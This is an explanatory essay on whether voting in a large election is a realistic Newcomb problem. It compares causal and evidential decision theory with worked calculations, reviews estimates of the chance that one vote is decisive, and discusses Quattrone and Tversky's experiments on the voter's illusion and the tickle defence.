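# Voting with like-minded voters as a realistic Newcomb problem

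## Why is voting in a large election like Newcomb's problem?

One vote almost never decides a large election, and voting takes time, so a citizen who cares only about her own interests seems to have no good reason to vote. Millions of people vote anyway, and political scientists call this puzzle the paradox of voting. One response is that because voters resemble each other, a person's decision to vote may be a sign that many people like her are voting too. The two main theories of rational choice disagree about whether such a sign can be a reason to act.

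Suppose a supporter would gain $10,000 if her candidate won and has no other stake in the result. Voting would take an hour that she values at $20. A million people will vote, and forecasters expect each of the two candidates to get between 47 and 53 percent. *Voting as a Rational Choice* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2007) puts the chance that one vote decides such an election at about 1 in 120,000. Her vote is then worth about 8 cents to her, far less than the hour it takes. But she knows that she is a fairly typical supporter, and that many of the several hundred thousand people who favour her candidate are weighing a similar hour against a similar gain. If she decides not to vote, that is some evidence that others like her are staying home too.

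### Newcomb's problem and the two theories

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard puzzle about such choices in 1960. A player sees a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already guessed her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed that she would take that box alone.

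Some people argue for taking both boxes because the money is already in place. If the million is there, taking both yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000; if it is not, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Taking both boxes therefore dominates, meaning that it does better whatever the facts outside the player's influence. Others point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while those who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. David Lewis, a two-boxer, wrote in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that one-boxers see themselves as picking either $1,000,000 or $1,000. He thought that nobody in the game has that choice.

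Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, and it favours taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news, judged by the probability of each outcome given the act. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* calculates EDT's expected values for a player who is 95 percent confident in the predictor. The expected value is 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000 for taking one box and 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000 for taking both, so EDT favours taking one. More generally, a Newcomb problem is any choice in which an act is evidence for a good outcome that it does not cause, so that the two theories can disagree.

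The supporter's hour has the same ingredients. Let *B* be what her candidate's victory is worth to her, *C* the cost of voting, and *p* the chance that her vote is pivotal, meaning that the election would have had a different result without it. The value of voting, compared with staying at home, is then:

CDT: *p* × *B* − *C*

EDT: [P(win | she votes) − P(win | she abstains)] × *B* − *C*

The difference in square brackets has two parts. The first is the chance that her vote is pivotal, which is roughly the *p* of the first formula. The second is how much more likely her candidate is to have enough votes without hers, given that she votes than given that she doesn't. If her choice carried no information about anyone else's, the second part would be zero and the two theories would agree.

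With the numbers above, her trip to the polls is worth about minus $19.92 under CDT. Under EDT, the trip is worth making if her candidate's chance of winning is more than 0.2 percentage points higher given that she votes than given that she doesn't, because $20 is 0.2 percent of $10,000.

### From two prisoners to millions of voters

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that Newcomb's problem is common in ordinary life, because it arises whenever two people who think alike face a Prisoner's Dilemma together. He was answering people who dismiss the puzzle because nobody has met its predictor.

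In Lewis's version, two separated prisoners may each take $1,000 or decline it. If one of them declines, the other receives $1,000,000. Each prisoner's own payoffs are these:

| | Partner declines | Partner takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Decline the thousand** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take the thousand** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are exactly the payoffs in Newcomb's problem. In both cases the agent can take a thousand and may also get a million, and nothing she does now can affect whether she gets the million. The only difference is that the million depends on a partner in one case and on a prediction in the other. Lewis removed that difference in steps. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. Nobody has to make a prediction at all, as long as the million depends on some process that *could* be used to predict the choice. One such process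 is running a replica of the agent through the same situation. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner.

A poor replica will do. Suppose the two prisoners choose alike with probability *c*, whichever choice one of them makes. Declining has an expected value, by EDT's reckoning, of 1,000,000*c*. Taking has an expected value of 1,000*c* + 1,001,000(1 − *c*), which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*c*. Declining is better when

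1,000,000*c* > 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*c*, that is, when *c* > 0.5005.

So EDT favours cooperation between prisoners whose choices match only slightly more often than two coin tosses would. Lewis gave the threshold in a general form, (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. It amounts to a simple condition: the million must be likelier, by more than *r*, given that the prisoner declines than given that she takes. The supporter's condition was the same, with *C*/*B* in place of *r*. The free hour plays the part of the thousand and her candidate's victory plays the part of the million. (Lewis himself would have taken the thousand however alike the prisoners were, since each will or will not get the million regardless.)

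*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action*, a philosophy manuscript, extends the argument from one partner to an electorate. The partners are now like-minded voters, people who favour the same side and reason similarly about whether to vote. Each would rather stay at home while the others vote, but if they all stay at home, their side loses.

A fellow prisoner controls the whole million dollars, whereas one like-minded voter has almost no influence on the result, so resembling any single one of them is of no use to the supporter. The resemblance matters because her choice is evidence about all of them at once. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 500,000 people favour her candidate, and that her voting is evidence that their turnout is a tenth of a percentage point higher than she would otherwise expect, which is 500 extra votes. If each vote adds 1 in 120,000 to the chance of victory,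 500 of them add about 0.4 percentage points, twice what she needs. It is disputed whether real voters' choices are even that informative about each other.

*Newcomb's Paradox of Voting*, by the philosopher Henry Shevlin, gives an extreme example of the resemblance. The forecasters at FiveThirtyEight have found a single "bellwether voter," you, whose turnout matches the election result 99 percent of the time. If you vote, your Yellow Party almost certainly wins, and if you don't, the Purple Party does. The forecasters keep your name secret, so nobody copies or pressures you. At 5:35 on election day you are still on the couch. The polls close at 6, it is raining hard, and a pizza is on its way. You do not live in a swing state, and most people have already voted or decided not to.

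Your vote can hardly change the result now, but you can be almost sure your candidate will win if you vote and lose if you stay home. If the 99 percent figure holds whether or not you vote, your candidate's chance of winning is 98 percentage points higher given that you vote, so EDT recommends going out in the rain for almost any serious stake. Shevlin's voter wonders whether this is magical thinking, which is close to what the psychologists Quattrone and Tversky called the voter's illusion. The voter eventually votes out of civic duty, without settling the theoretical question. Shevlin admits that no real forecast is this accurate, but Lewis's threshold doesn't require it to be.

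In one respect elections do not fit Newcomb's problem exactly. In Newcomb's problem taking both boxes is better in every possible state of the world. Abstaining is better in every state but one:

| How the other votes fall | She votes | She abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Her candidate wins without her | *B* − *C* | *B* |
| Her candidate loses even with her | −*C* | 0 |
| Her vote is pivotal | *B* − *C* | 0 |

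Dominance is only approximate because of the last row. A follower of CDT takes both boxes however likely it is that the million is there, but whether they vote depends on *p*. If the last row is likely enough, or *B* is large enough, CDT also favours voting and no longer conflicts with EDT.

### Is a vote nearly worthless under CDT?

The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024) that the value of *p* matters, because chances of one in a million and one in a billion lead to very different decisions when multiplied by a very large benefit. He objects to the view of some writers that the exact value hardly matters. The psychologist Paul Meehl, for example, put it below 1 in 10,000 in 1977 and didn't estimate it more precisely.

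Edlin and colleagues regard 1 in 10 million or 1 in 100 million as reasonable estimates of the chance that one vote decides an American presidential election. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated this chance using state forecasts made a week before the 2008 election. For each state, they multiplied the chance that it would be necessary for an electoral college victory by the chance that its vote would be tied in that case. A voter in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire or Colorado had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the presidency, and the average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance.

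More recent figures are higher. In *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election*, Eric Neyman used a forecast in which one extra percentage point of margin in Pennsylvania, about 68,000 votes, raised Kamala Harris's chance of winning by about two percentage points. One vote there therefore had roughly a 1 in 3 million chance of changing the outcome, and a vote in a typical swing state had a 1 in 6 million chance. A week before election day, with the race still close, Neyman raised the Pennsylvania estimate to about 1 in a million.

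A selfish voter still has no causal reason to vote, unless she enjoys it. If she has $10,000 at stake and a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, her vote is worth a tenth of a cent to her on average. Even Neyman's last figure raises that to only a cent.

An altruist gets a very different answer, because *B* now includes the benefit to everyone else. Suppose the better candidate would benefit 300 million people by an average of $100 each. The total is $30 billion, and a 1 in 10 million chance of securing it is worth $3,000, which is a good return for an hour's effort. As the electorate grows, *p* shrinks, but the number of people who benefit grows at about the same rate. In *Vote for Charity's Sake*, Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2008) compared voting in a battleground state to giving others $30,000 to $50,000.

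The philosopher Derek Parfit sketched this defence of voting in 1984. *Politics as Charity* quotes a calculation, adapted from Parfit's, that multiplies a trillion dollars by a 1 in 100 million chance to get $10,000 of expected public benefit. Parfit answered people who would rather ignore such small chances with the example of nuclear engineers. If each of many components has a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, engineers who ignore such chances will soon have one.

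Zach Barnett turned the sketch into a proof. Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, sets two conditions. The average benefit per citizen, *b*, must be more than twice the cost of voting, and the chance *d* of a decisive vote must be at least 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of citizens. Barnett counts a vote as decisive if it makes or breaks a tie, and assumes that a coin toss settles ties, so a decisive vote is worth half of the total benefit. Then

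½ × *b* × *N* × *d* ≥ ½ × *b* > *C*.

The condition on *d* is the surprising one. Suppose a million other people vote and the underdog has a 10 percent chance of winning. Upsets are usually narrow, so Barnett assumes that at least half of that 10 percent falls on results in which the favourite gets between 45 and 50 percent. There are about 50,000 such results. If an exact tie is at least as likely as any of the others, its chance is at least 5 percent divided by 50,000, or one in a million. In *Casting the Decisive Vote* (2023), Toby Ord independently derives a weaker bound, assuming only that the forecast of vote shares has a single peak. He finds a chance of at least 2*u*/*n*, where *u* is the underdog's chance of winning and *n* is the number of other voters.

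These bounds contradict some famous calculations by many orders of magnitude. The philosopher Jason Brennan imagined an election with 122 million voters in which the right result was worth $33 billion, and valued a vote at about $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰. Brennan's model treats each vote as a separate toss of a coin that lands for the favourite 50.5 percent of the time. With so many tosses, the favourite's share is almost certain to be very near 50.5 percent, so an upset is practically impossible in the model. Barnett shows that changing 50.5 percent to 50 makes the same vote worth over a million dollars. Real forecasts are uncertain by whole percentage points, so Brennan's figure is a poor guide to the value of a vote in a real election.

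Liron and Enoch (2023) make a better objection in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*. Suppose a candidate polls at 52 percent, but the pollsters may have missed a group of voters, in which case the true figure is 48. Then 48 is a more likely result than 50, the forecast has two peaks with a dip between them, and Barnett's argument fails. How much this matters depends on how narrow the peaks are. If each has a standard deviation of one percentage point, the chance of an exact tie is still about 5/*n*. At half a point, it drops to about 1/(37*n*), and an altruist might reasonably stay home. Few forecasters can claim that precision, so the dip probably weakens the altruistic case for voting in some elections without overturning it in general.

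Lopsided elections are a bigger problem. Ord's bound falls in proportion to the underdog's chance of winning. It is 1/(5*n*) when that chance is 10 percent and 1/(50*n*) when it is 1 percent. In a presidential election, the voter's state must also decide the presidency, and if a safe state ends in a tie, the national result will usually be a landslide. Gelman puts the chance of a tie in California, which has 15 to 20 million voters, at far less than 1 in 20 million. If the chance of deciding the presidency from a safe state were 1 in 10 billion, the altruist's $3,000 would fall to $3.

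*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* uses the example of New Jersey in 2020, where *The Economist* gave Joe Biden well over a 99 percent chance of winning. A Biden supporter there had almost no causal reason to vote, however much she cared about other people. But people like her also lived in swing states, where either candidate could win. Her decision could be evidence about whether they would vote, even though her own ballot could not count there, so EDT could give her a reason to vote that CDT could not.

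## Do people treat their own vote as evidence about other voters?

The New Jersey voter has an evidential reason to vote only if her decision is evidence about like-minded people elsewhere. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, the psychologists Quattrone and Tversky (1984) tested whether people choose diagnostic acts, which are evidence of an outcome, even when those acts do nothing to cause it. One experiment used cold water and the other used an imaginary election.

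### The cold-water experiment

Thirty-eight undergraduates signed up for what they thought was a study of the psychological and medical aspects of athletics. Each held a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could stand it, which was 30 or 40 seconds according to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023). They then rode an exercise bike and heard a short lecture on life expectancy. They were told that people are born with one of two types of heart, one of which goes with better health and a longer life. Half the students heard that people with the good heart tolerate cold water better after exercise, and the other half heard that they tolerate it worse. The researchers had made all of this up. Everyone then repeated the cold-water trial.

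Students told that higher tolerance was a sign of a healthy heart kept their arm in the tank about 12 seconds longer than before, on average. Those told that lower tolerance was the healthy sign pulled out about 8 seconds sooner. Keeping an arm in a tank can't change an inborn heart type, so the students could gain only a better-looking test result. The opposite instructions help to rule out practice, numbness or a wish to look tough as explanations, since these should have changed both groups' times in the same direction. It is harder to rule out that some students wanted the researchers to think they had healthy hearts.

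Afterwards, 29 of the 38 students denied having changed their time on purpose. The other nine admitted it, though many of them said that the water had changed temperature. About 60 percent of those who denied it concluded that they had the good heart, compared with about 20 percent of those who admitted it. Tversky said at a colloquium, reported by the Stanford University News Service, that people have to deny to themselves that they influenced the exam before they can infer that they are healthy. That is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence because 20 percent of nine people is about two people, and two more would have raised the figure above 40 percent.

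Quattrone and Tversky also made the bolder claim that many deniers believed they hadn't tried to shift their tolerance while also believing, without being aware of it, that they had. The philosopher Alfred Mele (1998) disagrees in *Real Self-Deception*. He grants that many students tried to shift and that most of the deniers were sincere. But he argues that a student who wants a healthy heart, and thinks a shift would be a sign of one, already has enough motivation to shift, so a hidden belief that she is trying adds nothing to the explanation. He compares her to Ann, who enrols in law school because she wants her parents' love but believes she is going only because she wants to be a lawyer.

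Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, reply that this account requires motivation alone to do a lot. Whatever makes a student hold on for longer must register both her natural tolerance and the faked one, so it has to manufacture evidence, not just interpret it in a biased way. The disagreement is important for theories of self-deception but less so for voting, because on either account the students acted for the sake of a sign.

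Acting for the sake of a sign is not quite the same as following EDT, however. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe the students' motive with a formula for the total utility of an act *x*, which can be written in simplified form as:

*V*(*x*) = *u*(*x*) + λ × Σ *v*(θ) P(θ | *x*)

Here *u*(*x*) is the ordinary pleasure or discomfort of the act, such as *x* seconds in cold water, θ is a hidden trait that the act may reveal, and *v*(θ) is how good or bad it would feel to discover that one has it. The sum averages *v*(θ) over what the act reveals, and λ is the weight the person gives to that average. The larger λ is, the more cold a student will put up with for good news about the trait, and when λ is zero, only the cold matters.

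The act does cause the relief that enters through *v*(θ). So a follower of CDT might also fake the test if she expected the fake to convince her, because a few extra seconds of pain could bring a good deal of reassurance. A follower of EDT would endure the cold longer because she thought a long life more likely given that she did. The cold-water results fit both motives, so they don't show which one the students had.

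Later experiments examined how people deceive themselves. Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014) found that women changed their pain tolerance in the direction they took as a good sign for their future skin, but judged that their effort had changed in the opposite direction. The same "effort denial" appeared when people searched for hidden pictures in a task that supposedly measured self-control. The earlier *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, 2010) reported four experiments in which people tracked dots as quickly as they could. Some participants learned that speed was a sign of above-average intelligence, and others that it was a sign of below-average intelligence. They deceived themselves only when the feedback on their performance was vague. Precise figures presumably made it harder to pretend that they had merely observed their speed rather than chosen it.

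Voting leaves much less room for this pretence, because someone who drives to a polling station knows that she went on purpose. But she may still learn something about people like her from her vote, since they make deliberate decisions too, whereas a student who knows that he kept his arm in the water on purpose learns nothing about his heart. People could therefore reason from their own vote to other people's votes without deceiving themselves, and the cold-water experiment can't establish whether they do.

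### The election in Delta

In the second experiment, Quattrone and Tversky asked 315 undergraduates to imagine that they supported Party A in a country called Delta. Parties A and B had four million supporters each, and another four million voters were non-aligned. Some students read that the non-aligned voters would split evenly, so the party whose supporters turned out in greater numbers would win. The rest read that the two parties' supporters would turn out in equal numbers, so the non-aligned voters would decide the election.

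A student's own ballot has the same causal effect in both versions. It adds one vote to Party A's total, and that vote is equally likely to be pivotal under either account of who decides the election. The terms *p*, *B* and *C* in the two formulas for the value of voting are unchanged, so a student who follows CDT should give the same answer whichever version she reads.

Under EDT, she also considers what her decision indicates about other people's votes. When party supporters decide the election, she belongs to the group whose turnout matters, and her decision to vote is evidence that the others in it are voting. When non-aligned voters decide it, she knows that Party B's supporters will match her own side's turnout, and her decision to vote gives her very little evidence about which party non-aligned voters will prefer. EDT therefore gives her a stronger reason to vote in the first version,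 provided she thinks other Party A supporters resemble her.

More students said they would vote when party supporters decided the election, as Quattrone and Tversky had predicted. The students seemed to treat their own decision as if it could bring like-minded people to the polls, which Quattrone and Tversky called the voter's illusion.

Concern for the expected effects of one ballot can't easily explain this result, but there are other possible explanations besides EDT. Many people ask themselves what would happen if everyone on their side stayed at home, and that question is more worrying when their side's turnout decides the election. Others would feel that they were letting the party down by not voting. Neither thought requires anyone to treat her vote as evidence about other voters. Participants also only had to say whether they would vote in Delta, while real voting takes time and effort,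 so the experiment is a poor guide to how much this kind of reasoning adds to real turnout.

Another complication for students who did reason evidentially is that people also resemble their opponents. A dull campaign keeps both parties' supporters at home. Suppose a student's decision to vote is evidence that turnout is 0.10 percentage points higher among Party A's supporters and 0.08 points higher among Party B's. With four million supporters on each side, that is 4,000 extra votes for A and 3,200 for B, so her party's expected lead grows by only 800. The gain depends on how much more she resembles her own party's supporters than the other party's, and that difference could be small even if turnout in general is highly correlated.

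### Influence or evidence?

The Delta answers also don't show whether the students thought their votes would influence other people or were only a sign of what other people would do. In a real election, the time of day could help to distinguish the two beliefs. A voter who believes she influences others should be less keen to vote at eight in the evening than at eight in the morning, because by evening most people have voted or stayed at home and there is hardly anyone left to influence. A voter who treats her vote only as a sign should be about as keen at either time, because her decision can still be evidence about decisions that other people made hours ago.

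In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), the psychologist Eldar Shafir and Tversky later suggested that people may also act as if they had an influence that they don't believe they have. They called this quasi-magical thinking. Some of their evidence came from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where competing is the dominant choice. Many participants competed when they knew that their opponent had competed, and also when they knew that their opponent had cooperated, but cooperated when they didn't know what the opponent had done.

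This pattern violates the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if you would choose the same act whichever way an uncertain matter turned out, you should also choose it while you are uncertain. Shafir and Tversky concluded that people often fail to think through the consequences of each possibility. They interpreted people's answers to Newcomb's problem the same way.

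However, a sufficiently careful follower of EDT would behave like these participants. Once she knows what her opponent did, her own choice gives her no further evidence about it, so she competes. Before she knows, her choice is evidence about her opponent's, so she cooperates if the two of them are alike enough. A similar pattern can arise in an election, where many supporters would stay at home if they knew that their candidate had already won, or if they knew that she had already lost, but vote when they don't know which. (A close election also gives them a small causal reason to vote, since their votes might be pivotal.) An observer can't tell from the behaviour alone whether a person has failed to think the matter through or has thought it through and accepts EDT.

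### Is "illusion" the right word?

A person who says "if I vote, people like me will vote" might mean that her vote will cause theirs. In a large election this is false, except for the few friends and relatives who hear that she voted. She might instead mean that her vote is evidence of theirs, which may well be true. She might also think this evidence gives her a reason to vote, which is where CDT and EDT disagree. Only the belief in influence is clearly an illusion. Quattrone and Tversky wrote of students imagining that they could "induce" others to vote, which suggests that the students believed in influence, but students who treated their votes only as evidence could have given the same answers in the Delta experiment.

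People might still exaggerate how much they can learn from their own choices. The false consensus effect is the tendency to overestimate how similar other people's preferences are to one's own. *Voters overrate favorite candidates* (White 2012) describes research at Northwestern University in which people gave their preferred candidate a higher chance of winning in every election studied, whatever their state or party. Charles Manski, a co-author of the research, called this one of the strongest empirical regularities he had ever seen. Committed supporters of opposing candidates regularly differed by 20 to 30 percentage points on a candidate's chance of winning, even though they could all read the same polls. Gaps that large are hard to justify by what one person can learn from her own preferences. But the research was about preferences, not turnout, and some of the gap may be wishful thinking.

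To some extent it is reasonable to expect others to do as one does oneself, and a simple model gives an idea of how much. Suppose a supporter expects a share *μ* of like-minded voters to turn out, and her uncertainty about that share has a standard deviation of *σ*. She regards herself as a random member of the group, so if the true share were 70 percent, she would put her own chance of voting at 70 percent. By Bayes' rule, the turnout that she should expect is:

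- *μ* + *σ*²/*μ* if she votes
- *μ* − *σ*²/(1 − *μ*) if she abstains

The difference between the two is *σ*²/[*μ*(1 − *μ*)]. If she thought every turnout from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, the difference would be 33 percentage points, but nobody is that uncertain about a national election. If she expects 60 percent turnout, give or take 2 percentage points, the difference is 0.17 points. If she can predict turnout to within about 1 point, it is 0.04 points.

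These small differences are close to what the supporter with $10,000 at stake needed. With each vote adding 1 in 120,000 to her candidate's chance of victory, she needed her decision to be evidence of about 240 extra votes. Among 500,000 like-minded voters, a difference of 0.17 points is about 830 votes, which is more than enough, while 0.04 points is about 210, which is slightly too few. Both figures err in her favor, since the model ignores any rise in turnout on the other side and she knows things about herself that distinguish her from a random member of the group. Whether her vote is strong enough evidence therefore depends heavily on how uncertain she is about turnout, and on how much of that uncertainty concerns her own side alone.

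The Delta experiment doesn't show whether people get these quantities right. It showed only that more students said they would vote in one version of an imaginary election than in the other. This suggests some people connect their own vote with other people's votes, but it gives no good estimate of how many people vote for that reason.

A voter who correctly judges how strongly their own vote is evidence about other voters still has to decide whether to act on that evidence. *Contrasting Rational and Psychological Analyses of Political Choice* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1988) returns to the rationality of voting alongside experiments in which shifting a reference point reversed people's political preferences. EDT recommends choosing an act because it is good news, whereas a preference that reverses when the same options are described differently is hard to defend on any theory. Presenting the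 two together obscures this difference by making the voter's reasoning look like another departure from rational choice.

The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy defended such choices at the colloquium that the Stanford University News Service reported on. Dupuy rejected the idea of self-deception and proposed two forms of rationality, one concerned with causing future benefits and the other with providing evidence of one's salvation. The example was the Calvinists of the Reformation, who believed that God had chosen them or passed them over at birth, and did good works as a sign that they were chosen. Tversky and Quattrone had argued that a Calvinist might try even harder than a Catholic, because Catholics could confess their sins or balance them with good deeds, while for a Calvinist a single sin was enough evidence of damnation.

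## Does evidential decision theory really recommend voting?

EDT recommends voting only if a voter's decision is still strong enough evidence about other people's decisions after she accounts for everything else she knows. In 1991 the political scientist Robert Grafstein argued that it often is, and used this to explain why so many people vote.

Wikisum's *Grafstein*, a set of graduate students' notes on the article, describes Grafstein's analogy. Suppose he wants to intercept a colleague who is walking to work and whose tastes are nearly identical to his. He should ask himself which way he would walk from the colleague's home to the office, and wait along that route. A citizen can learn about her political group in a similar way. If she is likely to vote, the rest of the group probably are too, and the group is large enough to affect the result. Grafstein then offered a formal proof that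 these premises lead to turnout at about the levels we observe.

This is a theory of why people vote, and it could be true even if their reasoning were mistaken. The same is true of *Evidential equilibria* (2013), in which the economists Dhami and al-Nowaihi use evidential reasoning to explain behaviour in voting, Prisoner's Dilemmas and other games where standard game theory predicts poorly. In *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 collection that includes a chapter by Grafstein, Spencer says Grafstein seems to believe that the world abounds with Newcomb problems.

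The philosopher Arif Ahmed accepts far fewer realistic Newcomb problems. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed (2014) argues that beliefs about causes play no special role in decisions. Part of his case, as Weirich (2015) explains in a review of the book, is that EDT is simpler because it needs no information about causes. A defender of CDT could reply with an everyday case in which ignoring causes leads to obviously bad advice, so Ahmed examines the supposed examples from medicine, economics and psychology. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, reports that Ahmed rejects most of them. The only ones he accepts as realistic are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where neither theory's answer is obviously wrong. In the same part of the book, he briefly argues that EDT can make voting in a national election rational. So on Ahmed's view, the two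 theories can disagree about voting without this counting against EDT.

*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* (*Journal of Moral Philosophy*, 2024) turns the argument into one about moral duty. It starts from act consequentialism, the view that an act is right if no alternative has better consequences. Most consequentialists who write about voting ask what one ballot would change. The paper proposes that they instead ask how good the world is likely to be given that the person votes, which is why its argument also applies to voters in safe states such as New Jersey.

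### A worked example

In an illustrative case, a candidate has four million supporters, and her rival will get exactly two million votes. Each supporter has the same chance of voting, but nobody knows what it is. One supporter's uncertainty about it follows a Beta(50,50) distribution, which is centred on 50 percent with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. That supporter is about as well informed as if she had watched 100 randomly chosen supporters and seen 50 of them vote.

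Her own decision is one more observation, so she should expect a turnout among the others of 51/101 if she votes and 50/101 if she abstains. The difference of 1/101 is about 40,000 votes. Victory is worth $1,000 to her, and voting costs her $10. The right-hand column shows the same election after excellent polls have narrowed her distribution to Beta(5000,5000), which has a standard deviation of half a percentage point.

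| | Before the polls | After the polls |
|---|---|---|
| Extra votes that her vote indicates | 40,000 | 400 |
| Chance that her vote is pivotal | 2 in a million | 20 in a million |
| Rise in her candidate's chance of winning, given that she votes | 8 points | 0.8 points |
| Value of voting under EDT | +$70 | −$2 |
| Value of voting under CDT | −$10 | −$10 |

The rise in the chance of winning is roughly the number of extra votes multiplied by the chance that any one vote is pivotal. If the number of supporters and the rival's total both doubled, there would be twice as many extra votes, but each would be half as likely to be pivotal. The size of the electorate therefore makes almost no difference to EDT's recommendation here.

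If a consequentialist's vote is evidence that 40,000 other people vote, it is also evidence that they each give up $10 worth of time, and she has to count that cost too. Suppose victory is worth $1,000 to each of the four million supporters, or $4 billion in total. Before the polls, under CDT she weighs an expected benefit of $8,000 against her own $10. Under EDT she weighs about $320 million against about $400,000. The benefit is 800 times the cost either way. So if an altruist's ballot counts in the same place as the ballots of the people she resembles, the evidence increases the benefit and the cost in the same proportion and can't change whether she should vote.

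Evidential decision theory can recommend voting in a safe state. Suppose that only a fifth of the 40,000 extra votes fall in swing states, where each has a 2 in a million chance of being pivotal. The expected benefit is then about $64 million, which is 160 times the cost. Under CDT, the altruist's vote has almost no expected benefit to weigh against its $10 cost. The safe-state voter is therefore the important case for people who care about everyone.

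### What if she has already seen the polls?

The table shows how much good information can weaken the evidential case for voting. Someone who already knows the polls and past turnout might get almost no further evidence from their own vote about what like-minded voters will do. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* offers several replies to this objection.

One is that the result in swing states is usually uncertain, so a vote still provides some new evidence about it. This is true but not enough, because someone can be completely unsure who will win while knowing almost exactly how many people like her will turn out. The candidate in the example has about an even chance of winning both before and after the polls, but EDT recommends voting only before them. With $1,000 and $10 at stake, voting is worth it under EDT only if the standard deviation of her turnout forecast is more than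 about 0.6 points. To get below that, she would need the equivalent of an honest and perfectly random survey of more than 6,000 supporters. Real surveys miss people, and some respondents say they will vote and then don't. So EDT probably recommends voting to most people with these stakes, although it might not to a voter who needed a rise of 5 points.

Another reply is that information can also strengthen the correlation. A voter might discover that she has backed the winner in every past election, or polls might show that other people are weighing the same considerations as she is. The polls would be more useful, because a record of backing winners is weak evidence. Even if people voted by tossing coins, about one in a thousand would back the winner ten times in a row.

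The paper also points out that many voters don't know what the polls say, and that what it is rational for them to do depends on what they believe. That is right, but it has the odd result that, in the example, a supporter who ignores the news has a $70 reason to vote and one who follows it closely has none.

### Does she already know what her vote would reveal?

The tickle defence is the argument that an agent who already knows her own desires and beliefs learns nothing more about their causes from her act. Philosophers developed it for medical cases. Suppose smoking doesn't cause cancer, but one gene causes both smoking and cancer. EDT seems to advise someone who enjoys smoking to give it up, because abstaining would be evidence that she lacks the gene. Almost everyone thinks this is bad advice. But the gene presumably leads people to smoke by giving them a craving. If she notices the craving,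 she already has evidence that she has the gene, and smoking gives her no more, so EDT lets her smoke. Ahmed endorses this defence, according to Schwarz.

It seems to work against voting too. Before the supporter decides, she can tell whether the candidate excites her and whether the rain puts her off, and she knows her age, education and home town. This weakens one of the collective action paper's main pieces of evidence, that members of the same demographic group tend to vote alike, because she can take her group into account before she decides. If these facts and feelings already provide nine-tenths of what her vote would reveal, the remaining evidence raises her candidate's chance by only 0.8 points, and the net value EDT assigns to voting falls from +$70 to −$2. For EDT to recommend voting, her decision itself has to provide at least an eighth of the evidence.

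Evidence about how people reason could remain. Two supporters may feel the same enthusiasm, face the same wet walk to the polls and still not know whether they will vote. If they weigh these things in the same way, each one's conclusion is evidence about the other's, and neither has that evidence until she reaches her own conclusion. This is how a Prisoner's Dilemma between similar people can survive the tickle defence when the smoking case doesn't.

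This may be of little help to someone who votes because of EDT. The anonymous Wikisum notes object that a person who honestly wants to abstain, but votes anyway, has no reason to think that others like her will do the same. If Grafstein took a route he disliked, he wouldn't expect to meet his colleague on it. The notes quote Grafstein's remark that "acting out of character cannot be the agent's expected, rational behavior", because nobody can change her type at will. But then a person who needs a philosophical argument to make her vote may already know that her type abstains. Her change of mind is evidence mainly about the few other people whom the argument would persuade. The objection is weaker against someone who votes after thinking "people like me need to show up", because that thought is common and many of her fellow supporters may share it.

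Ahmed's second version of the defence raises the same difficulty. In Schwarz's explanation, someone knows that smoking is worse news than not smoking, and that if she refrains, it will be for this reason. By refraining, she learns only that she is inclined to follow EDT, which is no evidence about her genes. Similarly, a supporter who votes purely because voting is good news learns that she is inclined to follow EDT. That is useful evidence about other supporters only if many of them follow EDT too.

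Schwarz doubts that people know themselves as well as the tickle defence requires. According to decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, given her actual beliefs and desires. She could do this while completely ignorant of what those beliefs and desires are. Ahmed suggests that she would discover a hidden desire as she deliberates and becomes confident of what she will do. Schwarz replies that if she is certain she will smoke, she has already made up her mind, and if she is only fairly confident, smoking would still be bad news.

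This helps the case for voting, because a vote can then reveal motives the voter didn't know she had and that other supporters share. But it also brings back the medical problem. Schwarz imagines a gene that causes cancer and, separately, a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and have cancer than avoid both. A woman lacks the gene but doesn't know it. She slightly enjoys smoking and very much wants to avoid cancer. If she refrains, she can be confident she lacks the gene, so EDT recommends refraining. Schwarz isn't fully convinced that the story is coherent. If it is, EDT's defenders can't deny self-knowledge to save the argument for voting and then assume it to avoid bad advice about smoking.

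### What if the other side turns out too?

As in Delta, the supporter's vote may also be evidence of extra votes for the other side. A plan to raise taxes on the rich, for example, might excite her and alarm her opponents. If the extra votes on the two sides were equal, EDT would give her no more reason to vote than CDT does.

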